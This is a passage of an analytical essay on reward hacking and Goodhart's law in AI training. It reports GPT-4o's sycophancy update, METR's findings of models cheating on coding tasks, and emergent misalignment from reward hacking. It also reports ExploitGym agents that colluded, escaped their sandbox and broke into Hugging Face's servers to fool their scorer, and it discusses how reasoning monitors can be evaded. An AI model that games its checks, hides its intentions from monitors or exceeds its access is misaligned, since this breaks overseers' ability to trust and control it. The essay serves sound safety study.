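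In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave a reason for dropping the KL penalty that is closer to the theory. The penalty keeps a policy near the answers the reward model was trained on. A rule that checks mathematical answers is not learned from examples, so it does not become less accurate on unfamiliar answers. Dropping the penalty is therefore reasonable if extremal failure of a reward model is the only concern.

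None of these recipes uses a chi-squared or Rényi penalty. Most limit the ratio between an answer's new and old probabilities to keep training stable, but they measure it against the policy just before each update. A hundred updates that each raised an answer's probability by 20% would make that answer about 80 million times as likely. Taylor's bound needs a fixed base distribution, so it gives no useful protection here.

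These reports come from companies that publish their methods, and the largest American developers reveal much less about their training settings. Researchers who study learned rewards still favour limiting how far training moves a policy. In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues described keeping a trained policy within a set divergence of a reference policy as a "consensus recipe", and their own rule ties the size of that limit to the amount of comparison data. This is compatible with the reports that drop the penalty, because they mostly concern rewards that a program can check. Like the nail factory's scales, such a check can be accurate and still fail to measure what the developer wants, and removing the penalty removes a limit on how far the model can go in exploiting that gap.

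## Reward hacking by reasoning models and agents in 2025 and 2026

Four failures between April 2025 and July 2026 occurred during the training and testing of commercial models. Developers and evaluators had no gold reward in these cases, so they had to infer what had happened to V from users' reactions, transcripts and, in one case, an intrusion into another company's systems.

### A chatbot update that flattered its users

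In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and the new version agreed with users too readily. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company completed the rollout on Friday 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The post gave no figure for how often the model flattered people.

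The proxy was a weighted combination of reward signals for such things as correctness, safety and whether users liked the answer. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial by itself.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the primary signal rates a candid answer 0.6 points above a flattering one, and two new signals each rate the flattering answer 0.35 points higher. A team that tested each new signal separately would see nothing wrong, because adding either one alone leaves the candid answer 0.25 points ahead. Adding both puts the flattering answer 0.1 points ahead, so training then pushes the model towards flattery.

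Causal failure fits best of the four mechanisms. Good answers cause thumbs-up ratings, so the ratings are usually some evidence of quality. But agreeing with users also causes them, and once training rewarded the ratings directly, the model could raise them by agreeing more. Extremal failure may also have contributed, if training moved the model towards answers more agreeable than any that users had rated before, but OpenAI published no measurements that would separate the two.

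The theory explains why OpenAI's checks failed. Before the launch, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and saw good results in their ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. But training had just optimized the model for user ratings, so this test largely shared the errors of the proxy it was meant to check. OpenAI needed a second test with independent errors. Its expert testers provided more independent evidence, and some of them felt that the model was slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it gave the user results more weight than the testers' concerns.

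Afterwards OpenAI added such tests, gave hands-on testing more weight, and committed to blocking a launch over bad behaviour even when the numbers look good. In a shorter post earlier that week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and planned to weight long-term satisfaction heavily instead. Long-term satisfaction is probably closer to V, but it is still a proxy, since a person can be satisfied for years with an adviser who always agrees.

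### Cheating on software tasks

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models independently of their developers, reported in June 2025 that recent models were hacking the scores of its tasks. It also tried telling a model not to. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reproduces the results:

| Instruction in the prompt | Share of attempts with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Original prompt only | 80% |
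| Use only methods the task's designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The code will help research on Alzheimer's disease, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

The percentages are round, so there were probably few attempts per prompt. With 20 attempts, a true rate of 80% would usually give an observed rate between 65% and 95%, so these figures are consistent with the instructions having no effect.

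The theory of incomplete rewards suggests why. A test suite gives the same score whether or not the model obeyed an instruction about methods. Unless the developer checks for obedience separately, obedience is an omitted attribute, and a model can learn in training that such instructions don't affect the reward.

A year later METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same basic set-up. METR counts a model as cheating when it raises its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows. In one task, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In the taxonomy, this is metric manipulation, a form of causal failure, because finding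 the answer this way raises the score without showing that the model can do the task.

METR normally summarizes a model's ability as a 50% time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes half the time. For Sol the figure depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
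| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The top of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. To see how the treatments can differ so much, suppose that ten attempts at one long task include three honest successes, five cheats and two failures. The success rate is 30% if cheats count as failures, 60% if they are discarded and 80% if they count as successes, so the task falls below the 50% line only under the first treatment. Counting cheats as failures assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly. Discarding them assumes that it would have succeeded as often as it did on its honest attempts, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly when it is stuck.

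METR considers none of the three figures robust. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions. The pass rate had been a good guide to capability and stopped being one, which is what Goodhart's original remark was about.

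The standard method also depends on detecting the cheating, which makes the detector a second proxy. METR is somewhat reassured that Sol misbehaved openly. It would worry more if later models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to evade detection. Ofria's digital organisms had already evolved to behave well only when tested, so evading detection does not require great intelligence.

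Rogero collects other rates. METR found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack the reward in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of a benchmark called MirrorCode. The coding-software company Cursor judged that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8 Max's successful solutions on another benchmark came from retrieving a known answer. These rates come from particular tests, some of which were easy to exploit. The research group Transluce found frequent cheating in records of real coding sessions, but classed it as severe in just under 2% of the sessions.

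### Misbehaviour that nobody had rewarded

According to Rogero, Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025, found that a model that had learned to hack its reward also became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Later training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

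The original hacks are metric manipulation again, but the taxonomy has no category for the spread to other misbehavior, and none of the formal results predicted it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that an omitted attribute falls when lowering it frees resources for a measured one, but sabotaging safety research does not improve a training score. The framework of Skalse and colleagues places no limits on how a policy that scores well in training behaves elsewhere, so it is as consistent with the model becoming more honest as it is with the spread.

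Anthropic had more success with inoculation prompting, which changes the training prompt to tell the model that reward hacking is acceptable. The model still hacks in training, but it is now following an instruction when it does.

Why this works is poorly understood. One way to think about it is to treat training on a reward as Bayesian updating, with the base policy as the prior. Suppose the base policy behaves like an obedient assistant 90% of the time and like a rule-breaker 10% of the time. Under an ordinary prompt, the assistant hacks in 1% of attempts and the rule-breaker in 50%, so updating on a hack raises the rule-breaker's share from 10% to about 85%. If the prompt permits hacking and both hack half the time, a hack is no evidence for either, and the share stays at 10%. The numbers are invented, and a neural network need not contain two such characters. But the example illustrates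 how giving the same behaviour the same reward could change a model differently depending on the prompt.

They also suggest why METR's instructions had so little effect. METR added them after training, when the model had already learned how to respond to such tasks, whereas inoculation prompting is used during training.

Inoculation prompting does not fix the faulty proxy. Later work found gaps, including cases where common remedies hid the misbehaviour until a particular context triggered it. Anthropic's researchers recommend inoculation prompting only as one of several defences.

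### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 cybersecurity tasks. In each task, an agent has to exploit a specified software flaw and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. Some of them found a way to exchange messages, escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

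OpenAI invited three researchers from METR and Redwood Research to investigate. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents used the improvised message board and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched never joined the attack, but over 90% of the 533 that had been active on the board for at least four hours when the attack began soon did.

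According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, so they did not need the answers. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded from it that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. Wijk and colleagues judge that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's technical report gives more weight to a search for solutions online. OpenAI's blog post *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) mentions both motives.

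The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version checked only the flag, so they could have passed by submitting what they already had, and the attack gained them nothing.

The benchmark had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may have no solution. These 198 tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

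A short calculation shows why impossible tasks are so dangerous. Let h be the chance that an attempt succeeds honestly and c the chance that it passes by a hack. The share of hacks among the attempts that pass is then c/(h + c). If c is 0.1%, the results are:

| Honest success rate (h) | Share of hacks among passing attempts |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 50% |
| 0 | 100% |

When a task is impossible, any solution that passes is a hack, even if the model rarely hacks. Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that choosing among highly rated states is safe only if the good ones greatly outnumber the corrupt ones, and an impossible task has no good ones. Rogero describes a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman that fits the same pattern. Models that did not hack its standard tasks sometimes hacked harder versions.

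ExploitGym was a test and was not used to train the agents. But OpenAI found tasks in its training data that could not be solved as intended, because of faulty set-ups or missing tools, and hacks that training had rewarded. One agent, which had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, found a way to reach the hidden library, copied it and received a positive reward. This kind of cheating became more common over the training runs that led to the model mainly responsible for the attack.

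### Opponents or score-maximizers?

In 2022 Gao and colleagues expected no adversarial failure because their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately. The ExploitGym agents did try to manipulate their scorer, and explained this in their written reasoning. Under the taxonomy, deliberate manipulation is an adversarial failure only if the agent has its own goal, W, that differs from V.

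There is a good case that the agents had a goal W of their own, which was to pass the check, and that they acquired it in training. Nobody was training them at the time, so the search for a way round the scorer was their own. They kept it up for days, and some of them rebuilt the message board soon after OpenAI had removed an earlier one. A study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, summarized by Rogero, supports this reading. The researchers gave OpenAI's o3 beliefs in which what people wanted conflicted with what the grader would reward. The model strongly favoured the grader, and more so as its training progressed. Training that produces such a goal resembles Manheim and Garrabrant's cobra effect, in which the regulator's own incentive creates the problem.

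Some agents even risked their own scores by running experiments that would probably ruin their task, to tell the other agents more about the scorer. OpenAI thinks the unauthorized cooperation grew out of training in which agents work together on a shared task. If so, W included something like helping other agents, which is neither V nor the agent's own U.

The other reading, which does not require W, is that training selected for whatever passed the checks and so produced models that try many ways of passing them. GenProg, a bug-fixing program, deleted the answer files it was tested against, and we can explain that without attributing a goal to it. An opponent would presumably hide its aims, whereas these agents wrote theirs down. OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers, as opposed to the automated grader. Wijk and colleagues found falsified records of the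 agent's actions in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, but these were small tests. Some agents refused to join the attack because they considered it unethical.

The second reading seems enough to explain the sycophancy update, since nothing suggests that ChatGPT planned to win better ratings. It also explains much of the cheating on software tasks. It fits the Hugging Face incident poorly, because the agents pursued the score through several stages of planning and misjudged what the scorer would reward. That misjudgment can explain their behaviour only if they were acting on a belief about the scorer.

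Even so, the choice of category matters less than it seems to. Manheim had come to think that agents cause the other kinds of failure rather than adding a separate kind. In ExploitGym, the underlying failure was causal, because an agent could obtain the flag without exploiting the flaw. The agents' planning explains how they found this out and why they went so far. A designer mainly needs to know whether closing a loophole will end the problem, as it did with Sims's falling creatures. But Rogero reports that when Alibaba's Qwen team blocked certain GitHub actions, its agents tried to get round the block with other commands.

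### Test suites and learned reward models

The theorems about noise and tails are of little use for analyzing test suites. Suppose a task is either done or not done, and it either passes or fails. Thomas and Kwa's light-tail theorem does not show that strong selection is safe here, even though the error X is never more than 1. The theorem assumes that V has no upper limit and that the error is independent of V. In this case V cannot exceed 1, and an undeserved pass can happen only where V is 0, so the error depends on V. A designer also cannot select harder by raising the threshold, because no score is higher than a pass.

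The curves that Gao and colleagues measured don't apply either, since they describe errors in learning from comparisons. For a written test, the relevant theory is the work on incomplete and corrupted rewards. Krakovna and Kumar's 2019 mapping had already classified reward tampering as a causal failure. This work described the conditions under which such failures could occur, but not how often a real model would find them.

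A small experiment nearly meets its assumptions. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained a language model with 8 billion parameters on yes-or-no legal questions. Their score depended on the amount of citations, legal jargon and words, but not on whether the answer was right. The score rose steadily during training, while accuracy fell from 50% to 7%.

Most of the fall came from missing answers. The model could write at most 256 tokens and had to put its answer at the end, but the score rewarded length up to about 308 words, more than fit within that limit. As responses grew longer, they crowded out the answer, and the share with a properly formatted answer fell from 90% to 11%. The KL penalty used in training did not prevent this. The result is almost exactly Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's shared budget, with tokens as the resource and the answer as the attribute the score omitted.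 Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that the model may also have learned to avoid committing to an answer, and that a run with a higher token limit would be needed to test this.

How bad this was depends on the choice of V. If a right answer counts as +1, a wrong one as −1 and a missing one as 0, the average fell only from about 0.10 to 0.03, because the model had initially been right only slightly more often than wrong.

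Anyone who had read the scoring rule and the token limit could have foreseen this failure before training, but failures of a learned reward are much harder to foresee. In 2026 OpenAI traced the odd frequency of goblins in several of its models' answers to a reward model meant to encourage a "nerdy" personality. Rogero recounts that the reward model gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, the models learned to mention them, and OpenAI then used their answers to train further models. Nothing in the intended personality suggested goblins, so someone had to look at the models' outputs to find the problem.

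A written rule is easier to analyse only if the designer can list what the system might do. ExploitGym's designers could not have predicted from their scoring rule that agents would attack another company to learn more about it.

### The remedies and the theory's list

Most of what developers did in response has some counterpart in the earlier advice, but they generally arrived at it after a failure.

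| Remedy in 2025 and 2026 | Nearest earlier advice | What prompted its use |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for sycophancy, and more weight on expert judgement | Measure V separately from U | The GPT-4o update |
| Graders that assess how an agent did a task | Replace the proxy as its gaps appear | Hacks found in training and testing |
| Rewards for stopping when a task is broken | None | The Hugging Face incident |
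| Monitoring of the model's written reasoning | Measure V separately from U | Experiments, then wider use after the incident |
| Stronger isolation | Keep the options from interfering with the measurement | Ordinary security practice, tightened after the incident |
| Training prompts that permit the hack | None | Anthropic's experiments |

The reward for stopping deals with impossible tasks directly, but its size is hard to set. Suppose that passing earns 1 point and stopping earns 0.3. An agent that maximizes its expected score will give up on every task where its chance of passing is below 30%, including difficult ones it should attempt. If stopping earns only 0.05, a hack with a 10% chance of working is still worth more than stopping. OpenAI says its graders reward agents for correctly identifying a broken task, which avoids this trade-off when it is known which tasks are broken, but OpenAI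 may not know this for the 198 unsolved tasks in ExploitGym.

The old saying's most practical advice concerns monitoring. The notes that reasoning models write before they act often reveal a hack. Baker and colleagues found in 2025, as Rogero reports, that penalizing suspicious notes in training can teach a model to hide its intentions while it continues to hack. The notes are useful as a measure partly because nobody has made them a target. OpenAI does not train against them, and METR counts this among the company's good safety practices. Theory may have had some influence here, since Baker's co-author Leo Gao had led the work on overoptimization curves, but it took an experiment to show the effect in reasoning models.

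Keeping the monitor out of the reward does not fully protect it from optimization. A team that keeps changing its training until the monitor stops raising alarms is still selecting against alarms, though with far less pressure than reinforcement learning applies. METR has a similar concern about repeated rounds of training. In July 2026 the monitors were not running on the ExploitGym tests. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

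Changing the prompt gave better results in 2026 than in METR's earlier trials. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's normal system prompt and surrounding software could cut the rate at which a model compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. This is consistent with METR's table, because OpenAI changed the software as well as the prompt and the two groups measured different things. OpenAI measured break-ins, whereas METR counted any reward hacking, and a model that stopped breaking into servers could still cheat in less obvious ways.

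Garrabrant's suggestion to keep the proxy secret from an opponent looks worse after the incident, though he already doubted that it would work against a very capable one. OpenAI had not hidden its scorer as a defence, but the agents were unsure what it counted, and that uncertainty drove them to Hugging Face. If they had known that only the flag counted, they would probably have submitted it, which would have given OpenAI a false test result but avoided the intrusion at Hugging Face.

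None of the four accounts describes a quantilizer or a similar cap, although one could have helped with the impossible tasks. If 0.1% of a base policy's attempts are hacks and every other attempt fails, a quantilizer that chooses at random from the top 1% picks a hack at most 10% of the time, whereas a maximizer always picks one. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board the more they reasoned. Reasoning is a form of optimization pressure within a single attempt, so the obvious advice from the theory would have been to limit it. But OpenAI considers persistence crucial for complex tasks, and the reforms in its blog post focus on monitoring, confining and retraining persistent agents.

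## Whether the results hold at every level of capability

The ExploitGym agents that reasoned more were more likely to join the unauthorized message board, which suggests that greater ability can make a faulty score more harmful. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt had already tested this idea in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). They built four simulated environments with misspecified rewards and varied the agents' capability by changing the size of their neural networks, the precision of their actions, the noise in their observations and the length of their training. They had defined the true goal V as well as the proxy U, so they could measure both.

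More capable agents often got a higher U and a lower V than less capable ones. In some cases, the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour beyond a certain level of capability, and V fell sharply.

In one environment, the agent drives a car about to join a highway. V rewards short journeys for everyone, while U rewards a high average speed. Agents with small networks merged into the traffic. Agents with larger networks stopped on the ramp, because a merging car slows the many cars already on the road. Suppose that ten cars travel at 20 metres per second if the agent merges, covering a kilometre in 50 seconds. If the agent waits on the ramp for ten minutes, the other nine travel at 25 metres per second. The average speed during the wait rises to 22.5 metres per second, but the average time to cover the kilometre doubles to 100 seconds.

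Tracking U gives no warning of such a switch. Suppose an agent can earn h points honestly or g points from a hack, both amounts rise smoothly with capability, and the agent takes whichever is larger. When it switches, h equals g, so U keeps rising without a jump. V can drop suddenly, because two strategies with the same U can have very different values of V. For monitoring, Pan and colleagues proposed the detection of aberrant policies as a research task and offered several simple detectors as baselines.

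Gao and colleagues had seen almost no effect of policy size in language models, but the two findings are compatible. Gao and colleagues compared policies at equal distances from the base policy. Pan and colleagues did not hold that distance fixed, and a more capable agent may move further during training. The faults in the rewards also differed. Stopping on the ramp is a single strategy that an agent either finds or misses, while a reward model may have many errors that even a weak policy can run into. Gao and colleagues also tested only two policy sizes, so there could still be a threshold at a larger size.

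### An agent that knows its environment completely

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund and colleagues modelled the most capable agent possible. The designer gives it a fixed proxy U in advance. The agent then learns how every policy affects the probability of every outcome, and follows the policy with the highest expected U. Both U and V are "consequentialist" objectives, meaning that they depend only on outcomes and not on how the agent brings them about. An objective that rewards a system for imitating human actions is not consequentialist, because it scores the actions themselves.

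The paper calls performance catastrophic if V falls below a threshold between two baselines. The first, the "contemporary value", is the best average V that a policy chosen without any information about the environment or V can achieve. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The second, the "primordial value", is the best average V that a superintelligent robot can achieve while maximizing a reward unrelated to V. This should be much lower, because such a robot may rearrange the world into something nobody wants. A catastrophe in this sense is worse than the best an uninformed policy could do, but it need not be a disaster on a human scale.

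One of the paper's examples is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. An agent acting at random would struggle even to get a change accepted.

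The main theorem gives the minimum amount of information about V that U must contain for the agent to avoid catastrophe. Let s be the safety threshold, and let b be the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of V in that baseline. An outcome's attainability is the probability with which a fully informed agent could bring it about, averaged over the environments it might face. If no outcome has an attainability above p, then U must convey at least D/p bits about V, where

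D = s·log₂(s/b) + (1 − s)·log₂((1 − s)/(1 − b)).

With s = 0.5 and b = 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the designer must supply at least 2.3 million bits. A person's choice between two answers supplies at most one bit. The designer would therefore need at least 2.3 million comparisons, about eight times as many as in the largest set that Aouad and colleagues used.

To see why p matters so much, suppose outcomes fall into a million groups and each possible environment allows only one group. The agent picks the outcome with the highest U in the group its environment allows. The designer doesn't know which group that will be, so U has to put a good outcome at the top of nearly every group. The theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so information about one group doesn't help with another. Each group requires about D bits, so a million groups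 require about a million times as many.

### How large the information requirement is

The result depends heavily on the independence assumption, under which an agent that learns one blackout is bad learns nothing about any other blackout. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version in which outcomes fall into known classes. Every outcome in a class has the same value, and different classes have independent values. The formula stays the same, but p now measures how reliably the agent can reach some outcome in a class.

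They argue that the requirement can remain huge because similar outcomes may be about equally attainable. In their extreme case, an environment allows either every outcome in a class or none of them. That seems wrong for broad classes. The power can stay on in countless ways, and a competent agent can nearly always achieve one of them, even though it could not achieve most of them. If it can achieve an outcome in that class 90% of the time, the theorem requires only about 2.6 bits.

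The paper's estimate for the coding agent may be too high, because D depends on how many bits it takes to find some safe outcome, not to describe a particular one. Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that a full contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. But if one outcome in a thousand is safe, finding a safe one takes about ten bits. It would take terabytes only if safe outcomes were rarer than one in 2 to the power of several trillion, and the theorem does not establish that they are.

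With D at 2.3 bits and p at one in a billion, the requirement is about 290 megabytes. Developers train language models on far more text than that, and the text contains a great deal about what people want, so we can't conclude from the theorem alone that the requirement is out of reach. This does not make such a model safe, because the requirement is only a minimum, and U could contain enough information and still rank the wrong outcome first.

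### Enough optimization, but not too much

Marklund and colleagues also prove a result they call Goldilocks' Law. An agent starts from the best uninformed policies and maximizes λ times its expected U, minus its KL divergence from that starting point. A larger λ means more optimization pressure. However few bits the designer can supply, some proxy and some positive λ give an average V above the contemporary value. The result requires only that some of the starting policies may turn out better than others in the true environment.

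When λ is very small, V changes at a rate equal to the covariance of U and V across the starting policies. If the covariance is positive, a little optimization increases V. Even a proxy with very little information about V can have a positive covariance with it.

This supports limiting optimization, but it doesn't tell a designer how much to allow. The theorem shows only that a suitable λ and proxy exist, and the improvement may be tiny. For the robot on the floor, any V higher than it gets by lying still would count as an improvement. Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule is usable, but it requires a reliable bound on the angle between U and V. Marklund and colleagues also suggest updating the proxy as the agent works, but their theorems don't cover this.

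### Proxies that pass almost every test

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) examines how accurate tests of a system's goal would have to be to avoid the problem before deployment. The paper calls a proxy catastrophic if optimizing it without limit drives V to its lowest possible level, whatever the method of optimization and the starting distribution.

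Their railway example has two trains, two switches and four possible settings:

| Setting | True goal V | Proxy U |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0 | 1.0 |

The proxy is right about three of the four settings, but a maximizer will choose the crash. In general, a proxy that is wrong about only one setting can be catastrophic if there are finitely many settings, V varies between them, and none has a perfect V of 1. If some settings are perfect, a proxy can be wrong about more settings without being catastrophic. With 1,000 settings, 100 of them perfect, and at least three different values of V, a catastrophic proxy must be wrong about at least 101 settings.

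No amount of accuracy is enough in their continuous model. For any true goal, they add a tall, thin spike to the proxy at the worst possible state. The spike can be so narrow that the proxy passes any test that allows even a small rate of error, but unlimited optimization will still find it.

These results concern the limit, so they don't tell a designer when trouble begins. Cross and colleagues use an optimizer that multiplies the initial probability of each setting by e^(kU) and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, where k is the optimizing power. Applying it to the railway with two different starting points gives:

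| Optimizing power k | Average V if all settings start equally likely | Average V if a crash starts at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.87 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

In the last column, the other three settings start equally likely. The proxy is equally catastrophic in both cases, but moderate optimization does better than none when crashes start out rare. Someone who tested the system only up to k = 10 would think it was working well.

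Cross and colleagues also extend Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's work to proxies that include every attribute people care about but weigh them wrongly. Optimizing such a proxy leads to a state in which no attribute can improve without another getting worse. The worst possible outcome is the state of this kind with the lowest V. Including an attribute, even at too low a weight, can therefore help a lot. In the earlier example with a budget of 10 and two logarithmic attributes, leaving one attribute out lets V fall without limit. Giving it one-ninth of the other's weight splits the budget into 9 and 1, and V ends at 2.20, compared with a best possible 3.22.

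Cross and colleagues prove that catastrophic proxies exist, but acknowledge that they don't show training is likely to produce one. They call their thin-spike proxy not particularly natural, and trained networks tend to learn simple functions. Still, the images that fooled Nguyen and colleagues' classifier show that learned functions can have large errors in places that ordinary tests miss. Nobody knows how often such errors coincide with a disaster.

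### Wentworth's case for exact definitions

These theorems about very capable systems all assume that the system maximizes a fixed proxy. Marklund and colleagues admit that this is not literally true of current AI. Developers usually stop training early and deploy a model with frozen parameters, and it does not explicitly optimize an objective during use. It might still behave as if it did, but researchers disagree about how likely that is.

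In *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that powerful AI will optimize so strongly that approximate proxies will not be good enough. He described two ways training on human labels could go wrong. People may label bad things as good, so the AI learns to produce things that only look good. Or the labels may be right, but the AI may learn a goal that matches them only in training. Either failure can look fine at first but become severe under strong optimization.

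Wentworth also rejected the idea that every proxy must eventually fail. He imagined engineers who want to stop a device from leaking secrets by radio. If they only make the correlation between the leaked signal and the internal signal zero, an adversary may still learn something from more complicated statistics. For example, suppose the internal signal is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the leaked signal is its square. The correlation is zero, but a leaked value of 0 reveals that the internal signal is 0.

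If the mutual information between the two signals is zero, they are independent, so no calculation on the leak can do better than guessing, however clever the adversary is. Wentworth calls a definition this reliable a "True Name", and he wants alignment researchers to find similar definitions of goals, optimization and human values.

The example shows that such definitions can exist, but also that one may cover very little. Zero mutual information between the two radio signals prevents leaks through the radio channel, but it doesn't stop an adversary from bribing an engineer, so it meets only part of the designer's true goal of keeping the secret. A definition of human values would have to cover every route by which an AI could affect people, including routes nobody has thought of.

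Wentworth concedes that people sometimes succeed without exact definitions. Markets and reputations solved the problem of useless nails long before economists had rigorous models of either. But he argues that people also made disastrous mistakes with markets and encryption, and that with powerful AI they might not discover a mistake until it is too late.

### Turner's objection

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, argued in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* that a grading rule no AI can exploit is unnecessary and extremely hard to build. If an AI cares only about how many diamonds an expert thinks a plan will produce, and not about the diamonds themselves, it has a reason to look for plans that fool the expert. The better it is at searching, the more likely it is to find one.

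Turner's alternative is to train an AI to care about diamonds directly. He compares a child who wants to do whatever their mother would judge to be hard work with a child who wants to work hard. The mother's judgement has to withstand every trick the first child can think of, while the second child has no reason to trick her. In Turner's account, values become active in particular situations and influence what a mind chooses to think about and do. They needn't be exact; for example, a person who stopped salivating at the word "candy" would still like candy.

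This also changes Turner's view of the optimizer's curse. A person who compares three research projects may overrate one because of a passing mood, but the mistake is usually small. Someone who searched every imaginable plan for the highest rating would find the plan that best exploited flaws in their own judgement. Turner expects an AI that can think about its own reasoning to avoid such searches, because it would produce fewer diamonds if it were fooled.

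Turner's critics replied that a powerful AI's plans will be strongly selected whatever happens inside it, so anyone making a proposal must explain why the selection would favour good plans. They added that instilling exactly the right values may be as unrealistic as building a perfect grader, and that an AI whose values were wrong enough wouldn't need to fool anyone, because it would compete with people for resources openly. Turner answered that a system with the present, imperfect values of a reasonably good person would probably be fine.

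His objection is strongest against theorems about a deployed system's goals, such as that of Marklund and colleagues, and weaker against theorems about selection. Best-of-n sampling selects for U whether or not the language model has the goal of scoring high, so the decline in V measured under it doesn't depend on the model's goals.

Reinforcement learning falls between these cases. It selects for behaviour that scores well in the situations that training covers, but it does not determine what goal, if any, produces that behaviour. Turner's proposal therefore requires rewards to be right in the situations the AI meets early in training. This is still demanding, but much less so than requiring a grader to be right about every imaginable plan.

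### Rival predictions and later events

In a forum exchange when GPT-4 was a leading model, a supporter of Turner's view set out predictions that could separate the two sides. He argued that anyone who believed human goals are fragile and hard to specify would naturally expect great difficulty in getting GPT-4 to help people. He thought that a model's behaviour comes mostly from its training data, and that even a fairly poor reward model can produce the desired behaviour. He counted GPT-4's helpfulness as evidence for his view.

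One participant replied that GPT-4 had turned out much as he expected. He thought RLHF would break down in opaque systems that were highly agentic and understood their own situation well. He did not expect those systems to follow requests too literally, because a capable system would know better. On this view, the evidence about chatbots doesn't count against the theory, but the theory still predicts failures in a particular kind of system, though he didn't say when.

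The evidence up to 2026 partly supports both sides. Reward models with known errors have helped to produce useful assistants, as Turner's supporter expected. These imperfect proxies did not ruin the systems trained with them at the levels of optimization that developers used.

The serious failures came from more agentic systems, as the other participant expected. The ExploitGym agents planned around what they believed about their scorer, and o3 increasingly favoured the grader over people's wishes as its training progressed. Turner's first child behaves the same way. The expectation doesn't fit the evidence perfectly, because many of these failures came from rewards for passing tests rather than from reward models trained on human preferences, and because GPT-4o's flattery was a chatbot failure.

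Turner's account is consistent with the agents' behavior, since training can instil a desire to pass checks as easily as a desire to do good work. But his proposal requires accurate rewards in the situations that arise in training. OpenAI did not meet even this weaker requirement, because it found that its own training data contained impossible tasks and hacks that had been rewarded.

The agents also did not behave like perfect maximizers. Some refused to join the attack, and others risked their own scores to help the group. This behaviour fits a system with many partial motives better than an agent with one fixed objective. Marklund and colleagues' theorem therefore describes these agents poorly, though more training on the same rewards could bring later systems closer to it.

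### Whether theory needs evidence

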